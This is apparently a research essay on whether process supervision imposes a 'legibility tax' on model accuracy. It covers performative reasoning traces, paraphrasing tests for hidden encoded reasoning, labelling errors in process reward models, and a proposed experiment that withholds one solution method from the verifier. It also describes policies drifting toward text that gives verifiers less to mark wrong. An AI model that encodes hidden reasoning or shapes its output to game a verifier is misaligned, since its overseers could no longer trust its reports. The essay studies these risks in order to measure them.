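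In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across nine models. Their internal measure of whether the model had settled on the right answer agreed with the text at only 61.9% of steps. In most of the mismatches, the model kept writing while that measure barely changed. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by 0.2 points.

Paraphrasing a model's reasoning tests whether the model depends on something other than the ordinary meaning of the text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes paraphrasing the reasoning after every step or every few steps. If performance holds up, the model probably doesn't depend on illegible reasoning, although even strong paraphrasing cannot rule out a hidden code. An early test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) found no sign that encoded reasoning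 was an important source of accuracy. Current models may lose some performance when their reasoning is paraphrased, but training with paraphrased text seems to help. A drop without such training is therefore weak evidence of a fundamental legibility tax.

The most direct way to check whether a finding of no legibility tax is misleading is to add an arm that must answer without writing any reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained such an arm on 40 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect on the answer and gave a verifier little information, the model that wrote reasoning did no better than the one that answered directly, and on average scored about 5 points lower. On tasks where the reasoning did well on either measure, it scored 18 points higher. A legibility experiment on the first group of tasks could show no tax because the model didn't need to reason in writing.

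Mixing problems that require written reasoning with problems that don't can also hide a real tax. Suppose both arms can solve 600 of 1,000 problems without writing anything, and the constraint lowers accuracy by 10 points on the other 400. The tax on the whole test is only 4 points. The team should use a separate direct-answer model to identify the problems that require written reasoning, and report the tax on those problems separately.

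## Test strategies that the verifier has not seen

Process supervision can also lower accuracy by discouraging good methods. A verifier trained only on familiar solutions may reject a correct one that uses an unusual method. Training then makes that method rarer, and the policy may settle on a worse one. The weak-verifier account predicts that a better verifier would recover the lost accuracy, while the intrinsic account predicts that some of the loss would remain even after the verifier had learned the method.

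### Why a verifier might reject a correct method

The way developers label training data makes these rejections likely. To label a step, they often have a model continue from it several times and check whether it reaches the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a PRM whose developers marked work as wrong only if all eight continuations failed. Suppose the model reaches the right answer half the time when it continues a familiar approach, but only 5% of the time when it continues an unusual one that is equally sound. A correct step then gets the wrong label 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸) in the familiar approach and 66% of the time (0.95⁸) in the unusual one.

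The developers also had a 72-billion-parameter model judge every step, and discarded cases where the two labels disagreed. This filter would remove many false labels, but it would also remove the unusual steps, so the PRM's training data would contain few examples showing that such steps can be right.

*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) found that a PRM trained on a weaker model's solutions was less help to a stronger model, and suggests a similar explanation, that the PRM may have given low scores to steps that only the stronger model could finish. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes the opposite labelling error, where a wrong step earns a high score because the model corrects itself later.

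PRMs can also score text too highly. Agrawal (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, points out that failed solutions often contain many correct steps before the first serious error, so PRMs train mostly on positive labels and tend to favour fluent, plausible text. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes how PRM-guided searches, given more compute, reach unfamiliar text that the PRM scores too highly. A test that counted only wrongful rejections would miss these inflated scores.

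An unfamiliar method is also different from an unfamiliar problem. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes between questions that are harder than those the PRM was trained on and unfamiliar steps that appear when a different model answers the same question. Lightman and colleagues found that their PRM still worked well on 224 recent exam questions in physics, chemistry and maths. This result on new questions doesn't show that the PRM would accept a new way of solving an old one.

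### Withhold one method from the verifier

The test needs problems with more than one known solution. The sum of the first n odd numbers works here too. One proof shows that adding the next odd number to n² always gives (n + 1)². Another pairs the numbers with the same numbers in reverse order. Each of the n pairs adds up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n² and the sum is n². A team could train a verifier on proofs of the first kind and see whether it accepts the second.

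The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect problems that each have at least two known methods, and sort the solutions by method.
2. Train one verifier without examples of method A and another without examples of method B. Each method is then familiar to one verifier and unfamiliar to the other, so the results don't depend on which method is harder to check.
3. Match the solutions for length and difficulty, and put them all in the same style.
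4. Have an exact checker, or experts who can't see the verifiers' scores, confirm that every solution is correct.
5. Plant an error in a copy of each solution, to catch a verifier that accepts everything.
6. Compare how often each verifier rejects correct solutions that use the familiar and the withheld method.

A method withheld from the verifier's fine-tuning probably still appeared in the underlying language model's pretraining data. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, gives a rough idea of how familiar the method is. Puzzles with newly invented rules would give better control over familiarity, though they are less like the problems developers care about.

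The team then repeats the test with a stronger verifier that has had the same examples withheld. The last two columns of this invented example are alternative results:

| Correct solutions rejected | Weaker verifier | Stronger verifier, as the weak-verifier account predicts | Stronger verifier, as the intrinsic account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Withheld method | 40% | 8% | 38% |

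With 200 solutions per cell, the standard error at 40% is about 3.5 percentage points. The fall from 40% to 8% is far too large to be due to chance. The fall from 40% to 38% is uncertain by almost 10 points either way, so it could hide a real improvement. Reducing this uncertainty to 3 points would take about 2,000 solutions per cell, or fewer if both verifiers judge the same solutions.

Even a precisely measured rejection rate of 38% would not prove the intrinsic account, because an even stronger verifier might succeed. An exact checker has already accepted these solutions, so any legibility tax applies only to overseers like the verifiers in the test. In a further condition, the team can show the stronger verifier a few hundred examples of the withheld method and test it on new problems. If rejections fall to 5%, the verifier only lacked experience. If they stay near 38%, it probably can't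 follow the method within its budget, which is closer to what the intrinsic account claims.

### Train a policy against each verifier

Rejections affect the legibility tax only if they change what the policy learns. Suppose the policy gets 90% of answers right with the withheld method and 60% with the familiar one, and that both verifiers reject every wrong solution. The policy's average reward for each method is its accuracy multiplied by the share of correct work that the verifier accepts:

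| Verifier | Withheld method | Familiar method | Method that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 | Familiar |
| Stronger, 8% rejected | 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.83 | 0.60 × 0.96 = 0.58 | Withheld |
| Stronger, 38% rejected | 0.90 × 0.62 = 0.56 | 0.60 × 0.96 = 0.58 | Familiar |

The weaker verifier pushes the policy towards the worse method, and accuracy moves towards 60%. This happens once the verifier rejects more than about 37% of the unusual solutions. A verifier that rejected 30% of them would still make many mistakes, but the policy would keep the better method. Accuracy may therefore jump at some level of verifier error, and a smooth curve fitted to a few verifiers could miss the jump.

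The starting policy has to use the withheld method reasonably often, or the experiment can't show that training reduces its use. At regular points in training, the team should sample solutions, record their accuracy, and have someone who doesn't know which arm they came from sort them by method. The team should also ask the policy to use the withheld method, because a policy that has stopped using it by default may still be able to.

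Switching to a stronger verifier late in a run may not revive a method the policy has nearly stopped using. If only one attempt in a thousand still uses the method, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain an example for the new verifier to reward. The stronger verifier should therefore be tested on a fresh copy of the policy. The experiment also needs an arm that rewards only outcomes and, where possible, one with exact step checks like those Kim and colleagues used in chess, because a policy can drop a method even when the verifier hasn't wrongly rejected it.

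One such reason is that some ways of writing give a verifier less to mark wrong. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that models trained with a PRM turned to concise, conservative responses, which often analysed the given conditions thoroughly and then drew the wrong conclusion. If the withheld method needs longer solutions, a policy might abandon it for that reason alone, so the team should also track solution length.

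### Process reward models and reasoning models

The closest existing evidence comes from Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of the PRM described above to guide seven models. At each step the model wrote five possible continuations, and the program kept the one that the PRM scored highest. Three of the models were reasoning models, and the other four were maths models that write ordinary worked solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent, without and then with the PRM's guidance:

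| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard maths models* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
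| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |

All twelve scores for the standard models rose, and eight of the nine for the reasoning models fell. The exception, R1-Distill-Llama on OlympiadBench, rose by 17.5 points, the largest gain in the table. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that PRMs consistently fail to help reasoning models. The losses are also small, between 0.7 and 4.6 points, and several could individually be due to chance, so the pattern across models is more convincing than any single score.

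Dontsov and colleagues blame style. They tried to predict the PRM's scores from its internal activations. For text from reasoning models, a linear formula explained more than 60% of the variation in scores by the second layer. For text from standard models, it explained almost none until much later layers. An early layer has had little chance to work through the maths, so this suggests the PRM was responding to surface features. They also found 50 internal features that were much more active on reasoning models' text. Forty of these responded to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters, and ten to mathematical content.

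This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Dontsov and colleagues selected the 50 features because they distinguish the two kinds of text, and formatting is an obvious difference between them. They didn't test whether switching the features off would improve the PRM's scores. *Reward Under Attack* also found that rewording a correct solution barely changes its PRM score, though ordinary rewording may be a much smaller change than switching to a reasoning model's style.

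Unfamiliar strategies seem a less likely explanation, at least for easy problems. The paper prints several models' solutions to 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS both pair up the terms, as three of the standard models do. Qwen3 then expresses doubt and checks shorter versions of the sum. Only DeepSeekMath uses a different method, adding the odd and even numbers separately, and the PRM's guidance still improved its scores on all three benchmarks. But one easy sum can't rule out unfamiliar strategies on olympiad problems.

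An experimenter could separate the two explanations by rewriting the reasoning models' solutions in the standard models' style, and vice versa, without changing the method. If the PRM's mistakes depend on the style, retraining it on varied text should help, but if they depend on the method, the withheld-method test applies. Choosing one step at a time may also cause some of the damage, because a reasoning model sometimes has to try a wrong idea before it finds a right one. The study used only one PRM and trained no policies, so it doesn't show whether training a policy to score well with that PRM would reduce the policy's accuracy.

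### Whether outcome training finds new methods

How much accuracy a policy can lose this way depends on whether outcome training produces unfamiliar methods. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that so far it doesn't. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with the same models after reinforcement learning on correct answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

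A measure like this gives full credit for rare successes. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 grade-school problems that the untrained model had rarely solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The trained model's solutions also had low perplexity under the untrained model, though this check covered only two competition problems.

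If Yue and colleagues are right, outcome training mostly makes a model's existing methods more reliable. A verifier built on a similar language model may then already have been exposed to those methods, which would limit the loss from unseen strategies. But some of these methods may be rare, and automatic labelling handles rare methods badly. If the model finishes a method correctly only 1% of the time, all eight continuations will fail 92% of the time.

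Outcome training can make a model lose methods too. In one of their runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Sampling more randomly from the trained model recovered only part of the difference between it and the untrained model. If a process-supervised policy loses the withheld method, the experimenter should therefore check whether the outcome-only policy lost it as well. If it did, the verifier would not be the cause.

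Yue and colleagues leave open that the conclusion may not hold for larger models or longer training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its earlier abilities. That is plausible because a model earns no reward on problems it never solves, and training on easier problems first could help it solve them. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k they tested. Experimenters can therefore use fine-tuning to give a policy an unfamiliar method.

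### Teaching a machine's strategies to people

In board games, training on results alone has produced new strategies. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and reached superhuman strength without studying human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether top players could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activations for directions that represent a plan, using positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. They kept an idea only if a second neural network could learn it from examples and if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same ideas.

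| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each score covers 12 or 16 puzzles, so the total is 13 of 52 before and 24 of 52 after. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent, then retreated the bishop to its best square. The grandmaster had moved the bishop there immediately, but called AlphaZero's version clever after seeing the calculations. On new puzzles with the same idea, the grandmaster's score rose from zero of four to two of four.

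The result shows that an overseer's ability to follow a strategy isn't fixed. A tax measured with untrained overseers could therefore shrink as they learn. But the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain may come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last phase. The players also had to find AlphaZero's move, whereas a legibility test would have them choose between a good move and a tempting bad one. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

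The study also can't show what share of machine strategies people could learn. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate ideas, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, which left fewer than 2%. People might learn some of the discarded ideas, since Schut and colleagues note that teaching a network may differ from teaching a person. To estimate the share that stays illegible, a follow-up would have to include a random sample of the ideas that failed the teachability test.

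### Machine-written mathematics as test material

Research mathematics offers harder material. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. A family may include alternative proofs of the same result, which a withheld-method test needs. Verifiers trained before the release can't have seen the manuscripts, although they may know the methods.

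Some of the results also come with Lean proofs, which matters because research-level proofs are hard to confirm as correct without expert review, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports Lean proofs for about 42% of main results. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts them for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The figures are compatible, since 42% of the 372 families is about 156 and a family can contain several manuscripts.

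Experimenters could also test whether a verifier prefers a repaired proof to the original. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one argument and revised fourteen others, and it has promised to keep earlier versions public. Experts would have to identify which revisions repaired a proof, since some only clarified assumptions or updated a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

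The collection has several drawbacks as test material. A new result doesn't necessarily use a new method, so specialists would have to judge separately whether the method is new. A Lean proof confirms the formal statement, but the written argument may still differ from it, as Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes proof. Results with Lean proofs may also be the easiest to formalise. A test within one specialty would also be tiny. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

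A poorly written proof could also be mistaken for one with an illegible strategy. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), one mathematician dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, and another reported that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. An experimenter should have several translators rewrite such a proof before concluding that nobody can follow its method. Testing the verifier on human proofs that also have Lean versions, matched for field, length and difficulty, would show how often it rejects correct research mathematics of any kind.

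*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, is a smaller collection with fewer gaps. It contains solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reports that all ten have Lean proofs with no placeholders. The model supplied the arguments, but OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts, so the style is partly human. Ten proofs are enough to test whether a verifier can handle this kind of work at all, but too few to measure its error rate. If it rejected four of them, the 95% interval for its true rejection rate would run from about 12% to 74%.
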